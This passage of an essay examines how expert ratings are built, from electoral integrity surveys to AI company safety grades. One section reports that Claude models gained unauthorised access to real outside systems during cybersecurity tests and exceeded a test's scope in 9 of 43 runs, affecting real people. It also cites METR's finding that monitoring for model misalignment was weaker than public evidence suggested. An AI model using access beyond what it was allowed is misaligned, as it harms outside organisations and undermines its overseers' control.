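| Protocols exist for deciding whether to go ahead | 75% | 50% | 50% | 75% | 10% |
| Procedures exist for escalating incidents | 75% | 50% | 0% | 10% | 75% |
| **Decision-making score** | 44% | 28% | 13% | 30% | 40% |

Each of these criteria is worth a quarter of a quarter of a quarter of the total, or about 1.6%. Having an executive risk officer with enough resources is worth about 0.9%. A reader who thinks that is too low can change the weight and recalculate the ranking. Readers can't do this with the AI Safety Index, because its reviewers don't write down their weights.

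In the 2025 paper, Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 34% and OpenAI 33%, followed by G42, an Emirati company, with 24%. Meta got 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%, while Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework. G42 may fully deserve third place, since advice from the people who wrote the criteria should help a framework meet more of them, but the result is awkward for a rating that is supposed to be independent.

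The scores are low partly because the criteria come from aviation, nuclear power and other industries that have had decades to develop their practices. To show what is feasible now, the paper also combines the best scores that any company achieved on each criterion. A company that copied all of these practices would score 51% overall but only 28% on risk analysis, where no company yet has strong practices for others to copy.

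Reports of these percentages can easily mislead. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) explained that 100% meant a company had implemented its measures in an exemplary way. SaferAI's own scale uses similar words, but its researchers read only the frameworks and cannot see what a company implements. They point out that xAI released Grok 4 without reporting its test results, though it had promised in its framework to share them. A company could also score well for setting danger thresholds that are too high to catch anything.

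FLI's safety frameworks domain uses SaferAI's four dimensions as its indicators and draws on evidence from SaferAI, but FLI's reviewers give the grades. SaferAI's paper does not rate Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral because they have published no framework, whereas FLI gives them a D- or an F. FLI's approach makes sense if the grades are meant to measure how safely a company behaves, because having no policy is a fact about the company. Missing answers in EIP's survey are different, because an expert's not knowing whether postal ballots were secure gives no information about whether they were.

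SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. The 2025 scores are out of date for Anthropic, which replaced its framework in February 2026. A rating based entirely on a document can become obsolete as soon as the document changes, but it is fairly easy to redo because the scorers need only compare the new text with the old.

### One author's scorecard

A single researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman, created AI Lab Watch. He decided what companies should do to avert catastrophic risks, weighted each category and scored the companies from public information. His assessment covered much more than the published frameworks, including safety research and the reports companies issue with their models. Stelling and colleagues cite its overall scores of 20% for Google DeepMind and 5% for Meta.

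Using one rater avoids some of the problems of a panel. There are no other raters to interpret 20% differently, and the author can become familiar with every company. But readers can tell a well-founded score from a personal opinion only by checking the reasons, and there is no disagreement between raters to show that a score is uncertain. Stein-Perlman also had doubts about the numbers. The detailed criticisms of the companies are just as useful despite this, since a criticism can be correct even if nobody knows how many points a company should lose for it.

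The scorecard has also had no update since 15 September 2025. FLI still uses the scorecard's list of the companies' safety research, but had to add more recent work and research from companies that Stein-Perlman had not covered. A project that depends on one person's willingness to continue cannot be relied on to produce a series of comparable scores, even if the first ones are good.

### Counting disclosures

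Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures what companies tell the public about their models, including how they obtained the training data, how much computing power they used and how people use the product. Its researchers check 100 indicators and give a company one point for each that it satisfies, rather than surveying experts or averaging letter grades.

The average score fell from 58 to about 40 in the 2025 edition. The researchers changed some indicators and added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so the fall does not by itself show that the companies rated in both years became more secretive. IBM, which neither FLI nor SaferAI rates, came first with 95. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney came last with 14 each.

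This is probably the easiest of the four ratings to check, because two people who read the same document should usually agree on whether it says how much energy a company used to train its model. But the index measures little besides openness, so a company that published a thorough account of its careless testing could score higher than one that tested carefully and didn't report it. FLI includes some similar questions under information sharing, where they affect only one of six domain grades.

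### The designs side by side

The closest counterpart to EIP would be a survey of several hundred people who study AI companies, each answering from their own knowledge. None of the four AI ratings works like that. FLI's AI Safety Index comes nearest because it uses outside experts, but its seven reviewers all receive the same evidence, and their average isn't meant to represent what the wider field believes. So a confidence interval like EIP's would not mean much for the index. Seven other reviewers might give different grades, but FLI did not pick its reviewers at random from a larger group.

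| | PEI index | AI Safety Index | SaferAI's ratings | AI Lab Watch | Foundation Model Transparency Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who judges** | Scholars who know the country's elections | Outside experts chosen by FLI | SaferAI's researchers | The author | A research team led from Stanford |
| **How many** | Just under nine per election on average | Seven in all, but not all in every domain | Two who score and two who review | One | A small team |
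| **Evidence** | What each expert already knows | A shared file compiled by staff, with answers from five of nine companies | The text of safety frameworks | Public information | Companies' disclosures |
| **Weights** | Equal for each statement in the additive index; averages of groups in the concept index | Left to reviewers within a domain; equal across the six domains | Fixed for each criterion; equal across four dimensions | Set by the author | Equal for each indicator |
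| **What is published** | Scores and individual experts' answers | The evidence, domain grades and overall scores, but no individual grades | Every score, with quotations and reasons | Scores and the author's reasons | The result for each indicator |

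## Whether the score measures what its name says

A team can follow any of these procedures perfectly and still measure the wrong thing. The simplest check is to look at cases where the right answer is hardly in doubt. A thermometer that reads 20°C in ice water is faulty, even if its other readings look sensible. EIP's index failed a test like this in the winter of 2016–17, and the failure was widely publicized.

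### North Carolina and North Korea

After the American elections of November 2016, EIP scored every state using more than 700 replies from political scientists to its 49 statements. North Carolina got 58 out of 100. Andrew Reynolds, a political scientist at the University of North Carolina who had advised EIP on its survey design, wrote about the score in a Raleigh newspaper on 22 December. He argued that the state no longer counted as a fully functioning democracy and placed it "alongside authoritarian states and pseudo-democracies like Cuba, Indonesia and Sierra Leone".

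Dozens of news sites repeated the claim, often as EIP's own finding. HuffPost's *North Carolina's Democracy Ranked On Par With Cuba* added that EIP had taken into account two laws that Republicans passed after the election to weaken the incoming Democratic governor. EIP could not have taken one of these laws into account, because the outgoing governor signed it on 19 December, four days after EIP released its data. The questionnaire also has no questions about governors' powers.

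Gelman replied on his blog on 2 January that twelve states, including Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, had scored lower than North Carolina. He also found in EIP's report on the elections of 2012 to 2014 that North Korea had scored 65.3 and Cuba 65.6, which put them in the middle of a table of 127 elections and well above Romania's 2012 parliamentary election. Both scores were higher than those of at least 27 American states. Gelman guessed from the response rate that EIP had perhaps three respondents for North Korea, "2 of whom were Stalinists".

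*The Year in Elections, 2014* (Norris, Martínez i Coma and Grömping, 2015) records that only two of the 35 experts EIP invited to assess North Korea's election responded, and it gives no confidence interval for the score. Three of the 38 experts on Cuba replied, and the confidence interval for its score runs from 45 to 86, roughly the gap between the scores of Belarus and Norway. The technical appendix showed that EIP knew almost nothing about either election, but the main table ranked both as if EIP had adequate information.

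Gelman's comparison with the American states has a flaw of its own, which makes EIP look somewhat worse than it should. The 2014 report gives the American election of 2012 a score of 70.2, but Norris, Martínez i Coma and colleagues (2016), in *The Year in Elections, 2015*, give the same election 63. Norway fell from 87 to 83 and Syria from 42 to 27. Stevenson says he asked Norris whether EIP had recalibrated its scores and she told him it had not. Yet the changes are very regular, and nearly all of them fit the formula

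new score = 1.25 × old score − 25.

This change would result if EIP switched from a simple percentage of the maximum, which starts at 20, to a scale that starts at 0. On the newer scale, North Korea's 65.3 becomes about 57. The state survey probably used the newer scale too, since Cuba, Indonesia and Sierra Leone, the countries Reynolds named, score 56 or 57 on it. In that case, North Korea was one point below North Carolina and ahead of at most twelve states, not 27.

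The old scale also undermines Gelman's complaint that North Korea scored above 50 at every stage of the election. An expert who gave a neutral answer to every question would have produced a score of 60, so North Korea's 53 for electoral laws and 54 for party registration were unfavourable.

Despite these corrections, a measure of electoral integrity that puts North Korea level with North Carolina has failed. Some of North Korea's scores for individual stages are stranger than its total. It got 84 for campaign finance, the highest score of all 127 elections and five points above Norway, and it came third for media coverage.

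A possible explanation for the first of these results is that an expert could honestly disagree that rich people buy elections in a country with no private donors. The media coverage score can't be justified in a similar way, because one of the statements behind it is that television news favoured the governing party. Either the two respondents gave very odd answers, or they skipped questions and EIP's imputation filled the gaps with estimates drawn from countries quite unlike North Korea.

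### Testing Norris's replies

Norris first replies that electoral integrity is not the same as democracy, which also needs other institutions, so a low score cannot show that a state has stopped being a democracy. In *It's even worse than North Carolina*, Norris adds that EIP had never compared American states with foreign countries in its own publications, and that whether anyone should do so is an open question.

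This is a good answer to Reynolds, and he and the newspapers seem mostly to blame for the headline. It is a weaker defence of the survey's design because, as Norris also says, EIP reuses its questions to keep results comparable.

However, the distinction between electoral integrity and democracy does not justify North Korea's score. Norris and colleagues describe legal bans on opposition parties as a major violation of human rights, and they define integrity by standards based on human rights. North Korea's election should therefore score near the bottom by EIP's own definition.

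Their 2014 report anticipates this objection, arguing that officials in a one-party state may run some parts of an election cleanly and efficiently, perhaps better than officials in a new democracy with a weak government. That is probably true, but it means the index measures at least two things, fair competition and competent administration, and by adding them up EIP lets a high score on one offset a low score on the other. North Korea got 83 for voter registration. One commenter on Gelman's post noted that the regime uses elections to monitor its population, and a government with that purpose has good reason to keep an accurate register. The questionnaire doesn't distinguish between a register that protects voters, as an accurate one would in Norway, and one that helps the police monitor them.

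Another defence is that the index, as its name says, records perceptions, so the North Korean score is a correct record of what two people thought. Norris compares it to Transparency International's index of perceived corruption. But if the scores only record opinion, so do the American ones, which Norris uses as evidence about American elections. She writes that nobody has seriously rebutted the evidence that those elections are flawed. She can treat the scores as opinions or as measurements, but she has to treat them all the same way, including the embarrassing ones.

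Norris's third reply is that EIP has already dealt with the problem. EIP dropped North Korea, along with Trinidad and Tobago, from the next release of the data because they had too few responses. In the comments on Gelman's blog, she called it cherry-picking to dwell on one highly untypical case when the survey covered 153 countries.

Getting too few responses is a sensible reason to drop a country, but EIP did not apply it consistently. In their report on 2015, Norris and colleagues kept other elections that had two or three respondents. The table below lists these elections with their scores on the newer scale.

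| Election | Experts invited | Replies | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, November 2012 | 34 | 2 | 56 | 54–59 |
| Mauritania, December 2013 | 36 | 2 | 41 | 34–49 |
| Mauritania, June 2014 | 40 | 3 | 46 | 21–71 |
| Cuba, February 2013 | 38 | 3 | 56 | 32–81 |
| Burkina Faso, December 2012 | 38 | 3 | 41 | 40–43 |

EIP removed North Korea but kept Sierra Leone and Mauritania, which had exactly as many replies, apparently because their scores did not look absurd. Norris elsewhere gives slightly different reasons for the removal, namely doubts about the responses and problems with the experts, and these may be nearer the truth. If EIP removes a case because its score is obviously wrong, the remaining scores look more reliable than they are. Readers could recognise the error in North Korea's score because they already knew the answer, but few could recognise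 an error in Mauritania's.

EIP now excludes one-party states, which is a better rule because it depends on facts about the election and not on who replied. By adopting it, EIP also comes close to conceding that the questionnaire doesn't work for elections in those states.

### What a correlation of 0.8 can hide

Norris's strongest evidence is that her index agrees with other measures. A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, from −1 to 1, where 1 means they lie exactly on an upward-sloping line. Norris reports a correlation of 0.76 across 151 countries with a measure of democracy that combines Freedom House and Polity, two long-running ratings of political regimes, and 0.82 across 140 countries with V-Dem's index of electoral democracy.

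This argument fits badly with her first one. If integrity is far from equivalent to democracy, as she says, then agreement with measures of democracy is only weak evidence that the index measures integrity. A more relevant comparison is with V-Dem's question to experts about whether an election was free and fair, taking everything into account. The correlation there is also 0.82, which is impressive for two surveys of different people at different times.

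An index can have a high correlation with an accurate measure across many countries and still be badly wrong about some of them. Suppose a perfectly accurate measure gives 150 countries an average score of 55 and a standard deviation of 15, roughly the spread of the Electoral Integrity Project's own country scores. Fifteen of the countries are dictatorships that deserve a 25. A faulty index gives all fifteen a 55 but scores every other country correctly. Its scores would still have a correlation of about 0.80 with the accurate ones.

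| | Accurate measure | Faulty index |
|---|---|---|
| Score of each of the 15 dictatorships | 25 | 55 |
| Scores of the other 135 countries | Correct | Correct |
| Average of all 150 | 55 | 58 |
| Sum of squared distances from the average | 33,750 | 18,900 |

To get the correlation, multiply each country's distance from the average on one measure by its distance on the other, add up the products, and divide by the square root of the two sums in the last row multiplied together. The products add up to 20,250, so the correlation is

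20,250 / √(33,750 × 18,900) = 0.80.

The faulty index is off by thirty points for every dictatorship, yet its correlation with the truth is about the same as the one Norris reports with V-Dem, because the 135 correct scores dominate the calculation.

Errors can cause trouble even when they are spread evenly across types of country. If such errors follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.8 means that predicting one score from the other typically misses by 15 × √(1 − 0.8²), or 9 points. About seven of the 150 countries would be off by more than 18 points, which is the gap between the United States and Germany in EIP's report on 2015.

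EIP's own figures confirm that one absurd score makes little difference to the index's correlation with other measures, so nobody could have discovered North Korea's score by looking at the correlation. Norris and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.73 with the combined Freedom House and Polity measure while North Korea was still in the data. The correlation was 0.76 after EIP dropped North Korea and added more than forty countries.

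Norris's index rates Cuba more favourably than V-Dem does and Ethiopia less favourably, though the ruling party won every seat in both. She acknowledges that these countries are difficult to classify, but a measure of electoral integrity should be especially reliable when one party wins every seat.

She has better evidence for her claim about the United States. V-Dem's expert ratings of how free and fair elections were from 2000 to 2012 put the country last among 28 Western democracies and 46th of 161 countries overall. This is stronger evidence than a worldwide correlation because it concerns the case in dispute. Scholars in both surveys could still share a mistaken view of American elections, but critics would need some evidence of that. EIP's index seems quite good at distinguishing Denmark from Burundi and fairly credible about the United States, but its score for any particular dictatorship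 may be badly wrong.

### Four things a safety grade could measure

An AI company's safety grade could go wrong in a similar way, by combining at least four things that sound alike even though a company can do well on one and badly on another.

| What the score could measure | Typical evidence | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| What the company says it will do | Safety frameworks, public pledges | The company may break its promises |
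| What it discloses | Test reports, answers to questionnaires | A careful company may be secretive, or a careless one open |
| What it does | Internal records, audits, testimony from staff | Outsiders rarely see this evidence |
| How safe the result is | Incidents, tests of the finished model | A careless company may have been lucky so far |

SaferAI states that its ratings measure the first. Stanford's transparency index measures the second. The AI Safety Index has a broader name and mixes all four. Its risk assessment domain is meant to measure what companies do, and its current harms domain comes closest to measuring how safe the result is.

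Mixing commitments with practice would matter less if companies that promised more also did more. But the Future of Life Institute says in its 2026 report that reassuring public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverge from the companies' commercial behavior and the laws they support. It concludes that stated commitments are an unreliable guide to practice. The safety frameworks domain nevertheless consists of judgments about stated commitments.

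FLI notes that companies control what they disclose, which makes it hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor strategy and implementation. DeepSeek's F for risk assessment could mean that the company tests for very few dangers or that it tests and doesn't publish the results. An outsider may be justified in assuming the worst, and grading on that assumption gives companies a reason to publish. But the company would need to test for more dangers in the first case and publish its results in the second.

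Some facts should raise a developer's score for disclosure and lower its score for safety practices. In August 2026 Anthropic published a long report on the risks from its models. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review by the blogger thezvi, lists among the report's disclosures an instance of AI agents running unmonitored and unrestricted with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this and criticism for letting it happen. A reviewer who has to give one grade must decide which matters more.

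An honest company can also mislead raters, because it doesn't know everything about its own practices. According to a cybersecurity blog's reading of the same document, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anyone who rated that safeguard during those months would have relied on the company's sincere but mistaken belief that it was working.

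### When a reviewer sees more than the public

The best available check on public evidence is to have someone compare it with private evidence. METR did this for the section of Anthropic's risk report on misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from the company's internal version in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July 2026, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or training.

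They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This result is a problem for ratings like FLI's. FLI's reviewers gave Anthropic the highest overall grade based on public documents and the company's answers to a questionnaire. If they had seen what METR saw, some of them might have graded its monitoring lower. Anthropic might still have ranked first, because the private evidence at other companies could be just as bad or worse. But METR's review shows that, for at least one practice, the public evidence made the company that publishes the most look better than it should have.

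METR's access was limited too. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on the internal report, so they were still reading Anthropic's account of itself. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it did neither, and the reviewers say their conclusions didn't change during the publication process.

METR had much more access for a second project, on how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive unpublished company data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models of July 2026 had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

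Readers have little chance to check this judgment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Giving an auditor access therefore replaces trust in the company with trust in the auditor, which is usually an improvement, but outsiders still can't verify the score.

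### Looking for a North Korea among AI companies

Gelman could easily show that EIP's score for North Korea was implausible because people already knew roughly where the country belonged. Ratings of AI companies have no comparable case at either end of the scale. No company is so widely accepted as safe that a low grade would discredit the rating, as a low score for Norway would discredit EIP's. At the bottom, Mistral's score of 0.33 looks reasonable for a company that publishes no safety framework, but this only confirms that the index can detect missing documents.

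A known case is useful only if someone other than the raters has established what the company did, the facts clearly reflect well or badly on its practices, and the raters did not know those facts when they gave their grades. xAI's release of Grok 4 without the test results it had promised meets the first two conditions. But it was public knowledge long before FLI's 2026 panel gave xAI an F, so the reviewers could have marked the company down for it.

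Incidents that became public after the evidence deadline of 3 June 2026 are more promising. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

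Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the company found the incidents. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that also involved internet access. It discovered the missed transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

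The January incident is almost an ideal test of timing because it happened five months before FLI's deadline, yet FLI's reviewers could not have known about it when they gave Anthropic a C+ for risk assessment. It is hard to say what the right grade would have been, since the mistake in the test set-up counts against Anthropic and the outside partner that built the tests, but the very large search that followed counts in Anthropic's favour.

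Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports a further case, in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of a test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, discovered this, so the discovery didn't depend on the company's willingness to look. However, the institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and the safeguards that come with Anthropic's general-release models were switched off. The case is therefore better evidence about the model than about how the company normally protects the public.

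Counting incidents would not solve the problem. Suppose two companies each have ten incidents, and one finds and publishes eight while the other finds and publishes one. The first company is far more careful but has eight times as many on its record. If raters penalised it for that, they would teach other companies not to search. Other developers have had incidents too, and *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) discusses one involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. But a fair comparison would require someone to search each company's records equally hard.

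An auditor with access to several companies could supply better test cases, because their actual practices would be known. FLI's reviewers would first grade the companies on public evidence, and the auditor would then reveal what it had found inside them. If companies with similar practices received very different grades, the index would be measuring disclosure more than safety.

METR has already tried something close to the auditor's half of this. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. These are also the four top-rated companies in FLI's index. The five companies rated below them did not take part, and they are the ones for which reviewers most need to know whether companies disclose little because they are secretive or because they neglect safety.

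## Raters who apply different standards

Two raters can read the same account of an election, agree on every fact in it, and still score the election 4 and 2 out of 5. One may regard three-hour queues at the polls as normal in a poor country, while the other regards them as a serious failure. Anyone who sees only one of the scores will get an impression of the election that depends heavily on which rater gave it.

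A rater's severity is their general tendency to mark low or high. A simple model of a score is

score = target's true level + rater's severity + error.

A rater's severity is negative if they are strict and positive if they are lenient, and it stays the same whatever they rate. The error varies from rating to rating and covers slips, moods and facts the rater missed. If an election's true level is 3 and there is no error, raters with severities of +1 and −1 give it 4 and 2.

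### Nested and crossed designs

In a nested design, different raters judge each target. In a crossed design, the same raters judge every target. Suppose Ana rates only election A and gives it 4, and Boris rates only election B and gives it 2. Ignoring error, all of these explanations fit:

| Explanation | True level of A | Ana's severity | True level of B | Boris's severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
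| A was better | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| They were equally good | 3 | +1 | 3 | −1 |
| B was better | 2 | +2 | 4 | −2 |

Two scores cannot determine which row is right, because there are four unknowns. Having a third person rate A adds a score, but it also adds another unknown, that rater's severity.

More raters help if their severities vary at random, since strict and lenient people tend to balance out. If severities have a standard deviation of 10 points on a 100-point scale, the average severity of seven raters has a standard deviation of only about 4. EIP's confidence intervals already allow for this variation, because it makes experts on the same election disagree. But if nearly everyone who studies country A is lenient, their average rating will be too high however many of them reply.

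Now suppose Ana and Boris rate both elections, with severities of +1 and −1, and the true levels are 3 for A and 2 for B. Ana gives 4 and 3, Boris gives 2 and 1, and the averages are 3 and 2. Both averages include the same two severities, so subtracting one average from the other cancels them, and A comes out one point ahead whatever the severities are. The averages themselves can still be wrong, however. If both raters were strict, both elections would get low scores, and no one could tell from the data.

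### How much this matters for elections

EIP recruits separate experts for each country, so its worldwide survey is nested. Its scores are comparable across countries only if the people who study Norway and the people who study Kuwait apply similar standards on average.

One reason to doubt this is that Norris found higher scores among domestic experts and among those who know the election well. The experts' age, sex and education made no significant difference. If domestic experts were 8 points more generous (an invented figure), an election with three quarters of its replies from domestic experts would score 4 points more than an equally good one with a quarter. EIP relies more on international experts in some developing countries, where it can find fewer domestic ones, and this would tend to lower those countries' scores.

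The finding does not show which group is right. Domestic experts might be more generous because they know more, or because they are used to their own system's faults. Severity may not explain all of the difference, either. Unless the analysis compared experts on the same election, domestic experts could appear lenient because more of them come from countries that run good elections.

*How seriously should we take the opinions of academics and experts* describes an early test of EIP's experts, a 2015 study by the political scientists Martínez i Coma and van Ham, one of whom worked for the project. They studied more than 800 experts on 66 elections held in 2012 and 2013. They measured how much the experts on each election differed from one another, and looked for causes in the questions, the experts and the setting.

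Experts agreed more on factual questions than on evaluative ones, and disagreed more on technical or hidden matters such as voter registration and campaign finance. Greater knowledge of the election did not affect how much they disagreed, though knowledge was measured partly by age and by how many questions a person answered, which is fairly crude. Strong ideological views increased disagreement. Apart from ideological polarisation among the experts, almost nothing about the country or the election affected how much they disagreed. Martínez i Coma and van Ham concluded that expert surveys are useful in autocracies as well as democracies.

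The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. Disagreement among the experts on one election can show that some rate more severely than others, but it can't reveal a standard they all share. For example, if every expert on Kuwait were a point too generous, they could still agree perfectly.

The same two researchers later wrote a paper on whether experts judge elections differently in different contexts, which is listed in the programme of the Electoral Integrity Project's *2016 Pre-APSA Workshop* (2016). In *Comparative Research is Harder Than We Thought*, Castanho Silva and Littvay (2019), who were outside the project, used its data to test whether experts on different regions understood the 49 statements in the same way.

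The method compares experts' answers to the several statements about each stage of an election. If experts on Africa answer one statement lower than their answers to the related statements would predict, and experts on other regions don't, the experts on Africa may be applying a different standard to it. The analysis divided the world first into five continents and then into nine regions, and tested two requirements. The weaker one is that the same improvement in an election raises the answers by the same amount everywhere. The statements about boundaries, voter registration and the electoral authorities met it fairly well. The stronger one, which comparing averages requires, is that equally good elections get the same answers everywhere, and no stage came close to meeting it.

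Some of the gaps were substantial. Castanho Silva and Littvay estimated that experts on Africa would answer the statement about fraudulent votes 0.42 standard deviations lower than other experts judging the same election. For one statement on boundaries, experts on Europe would answer 0.21 standard deviations lower. Western Europe was the most troublesome region, perhaps because its specialists have different ideas of what counts as misconduct.

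This is the best evidence that the problem is real, but the nested design limits this study too. African elections might really differ from others in how common fraudulent votes are relative to other polling-day faults, and that would produce much the same data. The test also can't detect strictness that affects all the statements in a stage equally, because a uniformly strict group would give the same ratings as a group judging worse elections.

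The second limitation matters more for the overall score. If answers have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points on the five-point scale, a gap of 0.42 standard deviations on one statement shifts that statement's score by about 13 points out of 100, but shifts an index of 49 statements by only a quarter of a point. A gap that size on every statement would shift the index by 13 points, and the test is least able to detect a gap of this kind.

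### Anchoring vignettes

One way to measure raters' severity is to have them all rate the same invented case, called an anchoring vignette, as well as the real one. The vignette might describe an election in which the count was accurate but the ruling party controlled the television news. Since everyone reads the same text, differences in the ratings should come from the raters.

Suppose Ana gives the invented election a 4 and Boris gives it a 2. Ana had also given election A a 4, and Boris had given election B a 2, so each considers the real election they rated about as good as the invented one. A and B are therefore about equally good, and the two-point gap between their original scores came entirely from Boris's stricter standard.

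Subtracting the scores assumes that every step on the scale is the same size. A more cautious method uses only the order of the scores. If a rater scores one bad and one good invented election, a real election can rank below the bad one, equal to it, between the two, equal to the good one, or above both. Researchers then compare these five positions instead of the original scores.

Vignettes don't require additional raters. In principle, one rater per target is enough if every rater also rates the vignette, which makes the method attractive for a survey that gets six or seven replies per election. But vignettes lengthen the questionnaire and add some noise, because a rater's score for the invented election also contains error. With one vignette, subtracting each rater's vignette score improves the results only if severity varies more between raters than a single rater's scores vary by chance.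 With four vignettes, severity needs to vary only half as much.

The method also assumes that everyone pictures the same thing when reading the vignette, and judges it by the standard they use for real elections. A specialist on Western Europe and a specialist on West Africa may imagine different things when they read that "some voters were intimidated". EIP included vignettes in its questionnaire, and Castanho Silva and Littvay used them to correct the answers before running their tests, but the regional differences remained. The two researchers suspect that specialists read the vignettes differently too, in which case the corrected answers would still not be comparable.

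Vignettes gave more reassuring results in a 2010 survey of experts on political parties. *Anchoring the Experts* (Bakker, Edwards and colleagues, 2014) found limited evidence that experts in different countries placed parties differently on an ideological scale. But it is probably easier to ask consistently whether a party is on the left than whether electoral authorities were impartial, so the result does not transfer well to elections. EIP's published index uses the uncorrected answers in any case.

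### Bridge raters

Another approach is to have some people rate more than one real target. If Carla rates both election A and election B and gives each a 3, then the elections are equally good. Ana, who gave A a 4, is therefore more lenient than Carla, and Boris, who gave B a 2, is stricter.

Every country has to be linked to every other, directly or through a chain. If each bridge rater covers two countries, linking *n* countries takes at least *n* − 1 bridge raters, or 169 for EIP's 170 countries. That minimum would work badly because errors build up along a chain. If a single score is typically off by half a point on a five-point scale, a comparison is typically off by 0.7 points through one bridge rater and by 2 points through a chain of eight. The results would be much more reliable with several bridge raters for each pair of neighbouring countries and some who cover five or six countries.

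Bridging also assumes that each rater is equally strict about everything they rate. Norris's finding on familiarity casts doubt on this. An expert on Kenya who also rates Ghana probably knows Ghana less well and, if Norris's finding holds for individuals, will tend to rate it lower for that reason. The bridge would then make Ghana look worse than it is.

*V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) lists both remedies, bridge coding and anchoring vignettes, among V-Dem's procedures for collecting data. Most V-Dem raters still cover only one country.

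### V-Dem's item response model

EIP averages its experts' scores, which is the standard practice according to *IRT Models for Expert-Coded Panel Data* (Marquardt and Pemstein, 2018). V-Dem instead feeds the ratings into an item response model, a type of statistical model that originated in educational testing. The model estimates how strict and how reliable each rater is, along with each country's level on the trait being rated.

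Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, set it out in steps. A country has a true level *z* on a continuous scale. Each rater perceives this level with some error, and the typical size of the error is σ, which is small for a reliable rater. The rater then has to turn the perception into one of a few answers, such as whether the authorities "mostly" or "somewhat" respect citizens' freedom from political killings. People draw these lines in different places, so every rater has their own set of cutoffs, written τ. The probability that a rater chooses answer *k* is

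F((τ*ₖ* − *z*)/σ) − F((τ*ₖ*₋₁ − *z*)/σ),

where F(*x*) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below *x*. In other words, it is the chance that the rater's perception lands between the two cutoffs on either side of that answer.

Take an invented country with a true level of 1.0, and two raters with these cutoffs:

| Line between answers | Lenient rater | Strict rater |
|---|---|---|
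| 1 and 2 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 and 3 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 and 5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

A level of 1.0 falls between 0.5 and 1.5, the range for a 4 from the lenient rater and a 2 from the strict one. If σ is 0.5 for both, each has a 68% chance of giving those answers. A plain average would be 3, but in the model both answers can indicate the same level. If the lenient rater's σ were 2, the chance of a 4 would fall to 20%, the same as picking one of the five answers at random, and the model would give this person's answers little weight.

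The model still needs bridge raters or vignettes. If a country's level and all of its raters' cutoffs rose by the same amount, every probability in the formula would stay the same. So if the raters for one country had no link to those for any other, only the model's assumptions could distinguish a well-run country from a lenient group of experts.

V-Dem aims for around five raters per country and year. Estimating reliability takes at least about three, because with only two raters, a disagreement doesn't show which one is unreliable. Each rater also has to supply many ratings for the model to estimate their cutoffs. V-Dem's experts do this by covering many years, but Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge that people often judge a whole period at once. V-Dem's software lets them drag one answer across the period, so thirty annual ratings may contain little more information than one.

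The model also treats agreement as a sign of reliability, so if four experts make the same mistake and a fifth gets it right, the fifth will look unreliable. Still, such a model is clearly better than a plain average when raters use the scale differently and there is enough overlap to show it. EIP has the experts' answers to 49 statements, but very little overlap between countries.

### What cancels in the AI Safety Index

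The Future of Life Institute's index is crossed within each domain, meaning that the same reviewers grade all nine companies. If one reviewer of safety frameworks is a full grade stricter than the others, every company's score in that domain falls by the same amount, and the ranking stays the same. The overall ranking is also unaffected, because the reviewers' combined severity in each domain shifts all nine companies' scores equally. Anthropic's lead over Meta therefore doesn't come from having more lenient reviewers. In this respect the index, with only seven reviewers, is better designed than the election survey.

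A reviewer's severity cancels out completely only if the reviewer applies the same standard to every company. In the governance domain, reviewers did not all treat missing evidence alike. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found "not much to evaluate", while others noted that there were no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers. A reviewer who gives credit for the absence of reported cases will differ from one who doesn't about these three companies, but not necessarily about Anthropic, which has a published policy to judge. Their standards then affect the gap between the companies as well as the level of the grades.

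Strict grading can also erase differences between low-scoring companies, because no grade is lower than F. If one company deserves a C and another a D, a reviewer who is one grade too strict gives them a D and an F, but a reviewer who is two grades too strict gives both an F. With so many Fs in the lower half of the table, strict reviewers may be hiding real differences between xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

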